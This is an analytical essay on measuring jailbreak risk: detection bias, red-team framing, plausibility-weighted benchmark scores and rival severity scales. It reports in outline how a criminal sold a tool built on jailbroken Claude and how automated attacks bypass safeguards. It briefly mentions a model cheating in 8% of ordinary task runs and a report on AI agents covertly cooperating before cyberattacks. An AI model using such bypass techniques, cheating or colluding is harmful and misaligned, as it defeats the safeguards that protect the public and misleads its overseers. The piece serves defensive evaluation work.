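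A case from 2026 shows how quickly that number could grow. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who used the name Trim. On March 31, Trim posted six techniques for getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus, some of which disguised the request as legitimate work. By June 21, Trim was marketing an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built around jailbroken Claude models.

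The tool took little money or original research to build. Trim reported paying $4 for access to Claude through an unofficial reseller, and combined Opus 4.8 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim claimed that one of the techniques worked in 90% of attempts, but this figure comes from the seller. The report doesn't establish how many people used the tool or whether they broke into anything.

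Once someone sells a jailbreak as part of a product, how often it is used depends on how many customers there are and how often they run it. Those customers may never see the prompt, so its wording and difficulty hardly affect them. Trim also recommended other models for requests that Claude refused. If attackers follow this advice, a stronger safeguard will reduce one developer's failure rate and may raise another's.

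The developer of a commercial service sees more than outsiders do, but its records cover only the attacks it detects. Suppose a service receives 900 clumsy attacks and 100 careful ones, and detects 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Its records will then contain 810 clumsy attacks and 10 careful ones, so careful attacks will make up only 1.2% of the records even though they were 10% of the attacks received.

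A developer who knew these detection rates could correct the counts by dividing each by its rate, which gives 810 / 0.9 = 900 and 10 / 0.1 = 100. This is importance sampling again, and the estimate again depends heavily on a few records. Each recorded careful attack counts ten times, so finding 5 or 15 of them instead of 10 would change the estimate from 100 to 50 or 150. In practice nobody knows the detection rates, because calculating them requires knowing how many attacks went undetected. Anthropic's figures for extraction attempts in real traffic have the same problem, since they can include only attempts the company recognised.

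The estimate also depends on the unit of counting. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's filters sent 660,000 queries, which a developer could count as 660,000 attacks or as one. In a review of conversations, Anthropic attributed more than 100,000 serious violations to a single customer. A rate per query can rise or fall sharply when one account arrives or leaves, even if most users behave as before.

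### How instructions shape what testers find

Developers can fully record the attacks that red teams produce, but the mix of attacks depends partly on what the testers were told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were simply to find bad behaviour of any kind, while others named a particular risk and listed its subcategories.

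They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them with PAIR against five open models. The table shows how success varied across the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly, in some detail, very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
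| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm, with one | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so their experiment gives the best evidence on those two features. The other features came with the five original sets of instructions, which differed in many ways, so examples may not have caused the higher success rate in the third row. The attackers were AI agents, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

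Most of the differences in the table are modest, but they are averages, and some individual differences are larger. On GLM-5.2, instructions that named physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when they named a more specific harm. Across the experiment, changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

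If a developer asks a red team for attacks involving weapons, most of the attacks it receives will involve weapons, even if users rarely attempt them. The proportions in the results therefore reflect q, which the developer helped to set, and can't be used to estimate p. A harm that the instructions left out may also be missing from the results because nobody looked for it.

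## Whether benchmarks should weight attacks by plausibility

Most benchmarks count every attack equally, so a string of gibberish that took a data-centre GPU to find affects a model's score as much as a request that someone reworded. A benchmark could instead weight each type of attack by how likely it is to occur. Nobody can yet measure these likelihoods well, but even rough weights can change which of two models looks safer.

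### The weighted score

Suppose attacks of type i succeed at rate sᵢ and have weight wᵢ. The weighted score is

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If each attack type's weight equals its share of real attacks, S is the share of real attacks that would succeed. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Type of attack | Weight | Success against model X | Success against model Y |
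|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | 0.90 | 2% | 10% |
| Publicly shared role-play | 0.09 | 20% | 10% |
| Optimised strings | 0.01 | 80% | 10% |
| **Unweighted average** | | **34%** | **10%** |
| **Weighted score** | | **4.4%** | **10%** |

The weighted score for X is 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 80%, or 4.4%. X looks more than three times as vulnerable as Y without weights, but less than half as vulnerable with them.

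X keeps its lead only while optimised strings stay rare. Its average failure rate on the other two types, in their old proportion, is about 3.64%. If optimised strings make up a share t of all attacks, the models tie when

3.64% × (1 − t) + 80% × t = 10%

This gives t = 8.3%, or one attack in twelve. Attackers now send one optimised string for every 99 other attacks, and the order flips back once they send more than nine. A single script sending many strings could cause that increase.

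A benchmark that leaves the weights out still has this problem, because an unweighted average gives each type the same weight, so the score depends on how the benchmark's designers divide attacks into types. If they split plain rewording into three types with the same success rates, X's unweighted score falls from 34% to 21%, although the model hasn't changed.

### Why likely attacks might count for more

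Image-recognition researchers debated whether the attacks they studied were realistic years before chatbots became common. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most papers on defending image classifiers against small changes studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. It gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will accept obvious changes, so the pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. A defence against changes too small to see would do little to stop this.

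Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and to favour rules that match a real situation. They did not propose weights, and their categories give no reason to weight fluent attacks on chatbots more heavily. Someone typing a jailbreak into a chatbot has no human observer to fool, so gibberish is as realistic as prose if it works. But strange text could give away a prompt injection on a web page that the user may also read.

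Evidence about real attackers more directly supports weighting. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify anyone who computed gradients to craft a real attack. They summed this up as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see a deployed model's gradients nor freely query it. If attackers on language models behave the same way, GCG's suffixes deserve very little weight.

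The comparison with language models is imperfect, however. Apruzzese and colleagues reported their finding before GCG appeared, and anyone with an account can query a chatbot. Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which used GCG to attack a malware detector, notes that an attacker could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. PRS attacks language models in much this way, and it beat GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. Real attackers may therefore use optimised strings even if they never compute gradients.

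Supporters of weighting can reply that simple attacks still work and developers should stop those first. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks and weapons. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. A developer who stopped such attacks would protect against far more people than one who stopped only optimised strings, yet both might receive the same unweighted score.

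Developers also have to decide which weaknesses to repair first, because they can't fix them all. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the American standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Software companies have faced the same choice for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random, and reports that EPSS can give the same protection with an eighth of the repair work.

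This is good evidence that likelihood can help defenders set priorities. But EPSS draws on records of real exploitation from several security organisations, whereas each AI developer keeps its own records of jailbreaks, which cover only the attacks it detected. EPSS also predicts exploitation only over the next 30 days, but a benchmark that fixed its weights at launch might remain in use for years.

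### How attackers and developers respond

Gilmer and colleagues also identify a problem with measuring the weights. Inputs that attackers choose without regard to the defender's model have a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. But if attackers tailor their inputs to the model, there is no fixed distribution, and attack frequencies depend partly on the defence being scored.

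Suppose some attackers learn which attack works best on each model and switch to it, while the rest keep to the old proportions.

| Share of attackers who switch | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 42.2% | 10% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% |

The models tie when 7.4% of attackers have switched. Y's score never changes, because it has no especially weak point for attackers to find.

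Supporters of weighting can answer that switching takes skill and effort, and that most people will try something easy and give up. This argument was stronger when experts had to run each search by hand. Boundary Point Jailbreaking and *Claudini* showed that automation has made sophisticated attacks much easier to produce, and tools like the one Trim sold let people use attacks they could not have invented themselves. A weight based on last month's attacks can be wrong as soon as such a tool appears.

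Attackers can also switch to another model. Oathout and colleagues tested six models in September 2026 with 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyberattacks. The most compliant, an open-weight model, gave a harmful reply to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. If an open model can do the job, few attackers have a reason to spend days on a well-protected one. This supports giving a low weight to attacks that take that much effort. But some attackers need something only the strongest model can do. They can't switch, and they may be the most dangerous.

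Past frequencies can't be used to weight attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Three new attack techniques got around seven of them. Weights based on earlier attacks would have given these techniques no weight. A benchmark could reserve some weight for an adaptive attacker, but its designers would have to choose how much without data.

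Weighting also affects what developers fix. Cutting X's failure rate on plain rewording from 2% to 1% would lower its weighted score by 0.9 percentage points, while making X immune to optimised strings would lower it by only 0.8. A developer trying to lower the score would therefore reduce failures on plain rewording first and could leave an attack that works 80% of the time. This is sensible if optimised strings stay at 1% of attacks, but leaving the weakness in place gives attackers a reason to use such strings.

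### When one success is enough

A score based on frequency doesn't account for how much harm each success could cause. In 10,000 attacks with the original proportions, 100 are optimised strings, of which about 80 succeed against X and 10 against Y. If a single success could help someone cause a catastrophe, neither model is safe enough, even though X has the lower weighted score.

One remedy is to multiply each attack type's frequency by the harm a successful attack would do. Suppose the people who use optimised strings are more capable and want more dangerous help. X and Y then tie if a successful attack with an optimised string does nine times as much harm as one of another type. At 1,000 times the harm, X's score is 73%, almost the same as its failure rate on optimised strings alone.

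Including harm answers the objection in principle, but it makes the score depend on another number that nobody knows well. Estimates of harm from a biological weapon could easily differ by far more than a factor of nine, in which case the ranking would depend on whose estimate the benchmark used.

### Who chooses the weights

The developer of X would prefer a weight of 1% for optimised strings, while the developer of Y would prefer 10%. With so little data on real attacks, either could defend its choice. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has seen similar disputes over individual jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that developers listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone how soon to update safeguards.

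The benchmark's designers can limit this problem by having someone independent set the weights before testing begins. They can also publish the success rate for each type of attack, so that readers can apply their own weights, and state the weights at which the ranking changes. Readers can judge the result better if they know that X loses its lead when optimised strings exceed 8.3% of attacks than if they see only the figures 4.4% and 10%.

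### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The case for weighting is much stronger for accidental failures. Someone who makes a spelling mistake or asks an ambiguous medical question isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, and won't go looking for another failure once the developer repairs one. Past traffic is a reasonable guide to next month's, even though the mix of questions changes as a service gains users and features. A weighted score can therefore estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

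Suppose a model has two weaknesses, each causing 50 failures a day, and the developer fixes one. If the failures are accidents, the total falls from 100 to 50. If they are attacks and every attacker moves to the other weakness, which works equally well, the total stays at 100. If half the attackers move and the rest give up, it falls to 75. The developer can't tell from the original frequencies which outcome will happen.

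Gray Swan reports some failures caused by attacks separately from some that occur on ordinary tasks. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single jailbreak attempt had a 6.2% chance of succeeding for biological misuse. On ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, the model cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs. Combining the two figures would mix a result that depends on an attacker's choices with one that doesn't.

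The same misspelled request can contain typos a user made by accident or typos an attacker added deliberately using the Best-of-N attack. A developer can estimate from ordinary traffic how often the accidents happen, but that estimate doesn't predict how many misspelled requests an attacker will send, because an attacker running Best-of-N can send thousands in an afternoon.

### Limits, costs and separate scores

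Benchmarks can account for realism without estimating how often each attack occurs, for example by limiting which attacks count. Boreiko and colleagues do this with a rule against unnatural text. MLCommons limited version 0.5 of its benchmark to publicly known attacks, and its later work on method (MLCommons, 2026) concentrates on single-message attacks that need only the public prompt interface.

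A benchmark that limits which attacks it includes gives the rest no weight. That is reasonable for attacks that need access to a commercial model's parameters, but a single-message benchmark also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, however common they become.

Another approach is to measure what a successful attack costs. In the example below, each try succeeds independently at the rate given earlier, so the average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by that rate.

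| Type of attack | Invented cost of one try | Average cost of a success against X | Average cost of a success against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | $1 | $50 | $10 |
| Publicly shared role-play | $2 | $10 | $20 |
| Optimised string | $40 | $50 | $400 |

An attacker who knows these prices can break either model for an average of $10, using role-play on X and plain rewording on Y. If automation cuts the cost of an optimised string from $40 to $4, the average cost of the cheapest way to break X falls to $5, while for Y it stays at $10. The measure therefore captures one of the main effects of automation without requiring an estimate of how many people will attack.

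*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses this kind of measure to compare four leading models under identical conditions. Unlike a weighted score, the cost does not fall because an attack is rare. But a monetary cost leaves out other deterrents, such as the risk of losing an account. A low price also matters more when the information is dangerous, so evaluators have to consider both the cost and what the attacker gets for it.

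A third option is to report a separate score for each type of attacker, based on the best attack available to that attacker.

| Attacker | Available attacks | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Plain rewording | 2% | 10% |
| Unskilled but persistent | Rewording and published jailbreaks | 20% | 10% |
| Skilled, with automated search | All three types | 80% | 10% |

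X scores better against casual users and worse against everyone else, which neither average shows. A company running a homework helper may care most about the first row, while the developer of a model that could help design weapons may care most about the last. If someone publishes an easy tool for producing optimised strings, X's figure in the second row rises to 80%, and nobody has to estimate how many people use the tool.

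The drawback of separate scores is that they may not produce a single winner, so a buyer or regulator may still have to choose. The types of attacker also shouldn't be defined by skill alone, because an unskilled person can buy a tool that an expert made. A tester should state what each attacker can obtain, how much they can spend and how long they can keep trying. With those details, separate scores suit deliberate attacks better than a weighted average does.

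### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Severity scales rate individual jailbreaks instead of whole models. Interest in them grew after a dispute in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. The government relied on a report from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner" and barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew it from public use.

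According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the behaviour that had caused concern. Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for deciding how much this mattered. Anthropic proposed one when it restored access. It soon published a fuller draft, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme.

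Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | The attacker could do as much with existing tools |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
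| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, perhaps after one prompt | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level if they think the calculation understates the risk, but they may not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a particularly dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other jailbreaks that makes them all more harmful.

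The first two axes measure what an attacker gains. The other two, ease and discoverability, affect how likely people are to use the jailbreak and how soon. They therefore work somewhat like plausibility weights, but Anthropic adds them to the other scores instead of multiplying. The difference matters for a dangerous jailbreak that few people know, because multiplying by a low discoverability weight would shrink its whole score, while adding a low discoverability score leaves the points for danger intact.

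| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, secret and hard to use | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Minor, public and easy to use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

Adding the scores ranks the minor jailbreak first. Multiplying them would be worse, because the powerful jailbreak's zero for discoverability would make its total zero. Assessors can correct the ranking by raising a level, but only if they notice the problem and agree that it is serious. The rule against lowering a level gives limited protection against self-serving ratings, because a developer that scores its own jailbreaks can still choose low numbers on each axis.

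Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In its example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021 is severe, because by assumption no other tool or model could have found it then. Today the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Its severity level would therefore fall to CJS-0, even though the model had done the same thing.

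This drop doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because it comes from a later assessment. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. By the same reasoning, the jailbreak at the centre of the June dispute would probably have scored low for capability gain if, as Anthropic had argued, weaker models could match it.

Discoverability can change even faster. CNAS reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Anthropic's Anvil system has also beaten human testers within a day or two. Someone else's automated search may therefore be able to find a technique that took its first finder months, even if the finder tells nobody. To account for this, assessors could measure how long an automated attacker takes to find the same technique or one that works as well.

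### Criticisms and rival scales

Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four axes a solid foundation but criticises them for leaving out where the model is used. The same jailbreak can do little damage in a customer-service chatbot and a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has the same weakness. According to Resilient Cyber, it takes no account of whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can reach the affected system, or can automate the attack. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision framework, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

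A developer could reply that it can't know how every customer uses its model, so it should rate the technique and let customers adjust the rating. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores.

The article also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates weaknesses in their own products. It suggests that a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, would be a better owner. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are people from NIST, the American National Security Agency and Anthropic. The author therefore has an interest in the recommendation, but the concern about ownership is reasonable.

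CNAS would give the job of rating jailbreaks to the American government. It proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single message, a conversation, or a long task carried out by an agent.
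- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the result is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

CNAS would have officials use these to choose a response, from a simple patch to identity checks or withdrawal of the model. It does not combine them into a single number, which keeps a minor public jailbreak from outranking a powerful secret one but leaves officials more room to disagree.

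The bug bounty programme 0DIN, by contrast, uses fixed weights. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the JEF score, which runs from 0 to 10 and has four parts: the number of vendors a technique affects (25%), the number of models it affects (15%), its flexibility across subjects (30%) and the danger of its output (30%). None of these parts measures how likely attackers are to obtain the technique. Because the parts are added, a jailbreak with completely harmless output could in principle score 7, whereas Anthropic's scale would give it CJS-0. However, 0DIN only accepts submissions that score at least 70% on a separate test, which should exclude most useless jailbreaks.

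The weights can also change which technique ranks higher. Suppose technique A scores 1 each for vendors and models and 0.2 for each of the other two terms, while technique B scores 0.2 each for vendors and models and 0.8 for each of the others. 0DIN's weights give A 5.2 and B 5.6. Equal weights would give A 6.0 and B 5.0. A fixed formula makes scores consistent and lets outsiders check them, but the weights still need justification.

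Oathout and colleagues rate each finding from P2 (medium) to P0 (critical), based on what the user asked for and how much help the model gave. If a model supplies a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code but critical when the user named a target. This accounts for apparent intent, which the other scales largely leave out, though an attacker can hide their intent by not mentioning the target.

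| Scale | What it rates | How likelihood of use enters |
|---|---|---|
| CJS (Anthropic) | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Ease and discoverability, added to the other scores |
| CNAS proposal | Any reported jailbreak | Diffusion, judged separately |
| JEF (0DIN) | Jailbreak techniques | Not included |
| P0 to P2 (Oathout and colleagues) | Conversations in cybersecurity tests | Not included |

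The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal, which Ferreira compares to CVSS, also includes ease of use. Its other two criteria, capability gained and scope, closely resemble Anthropic's first two axes, so the companies may be converging on one approach. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House is not publicly releasing its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models, so outside researchers can't compare it with these scales.
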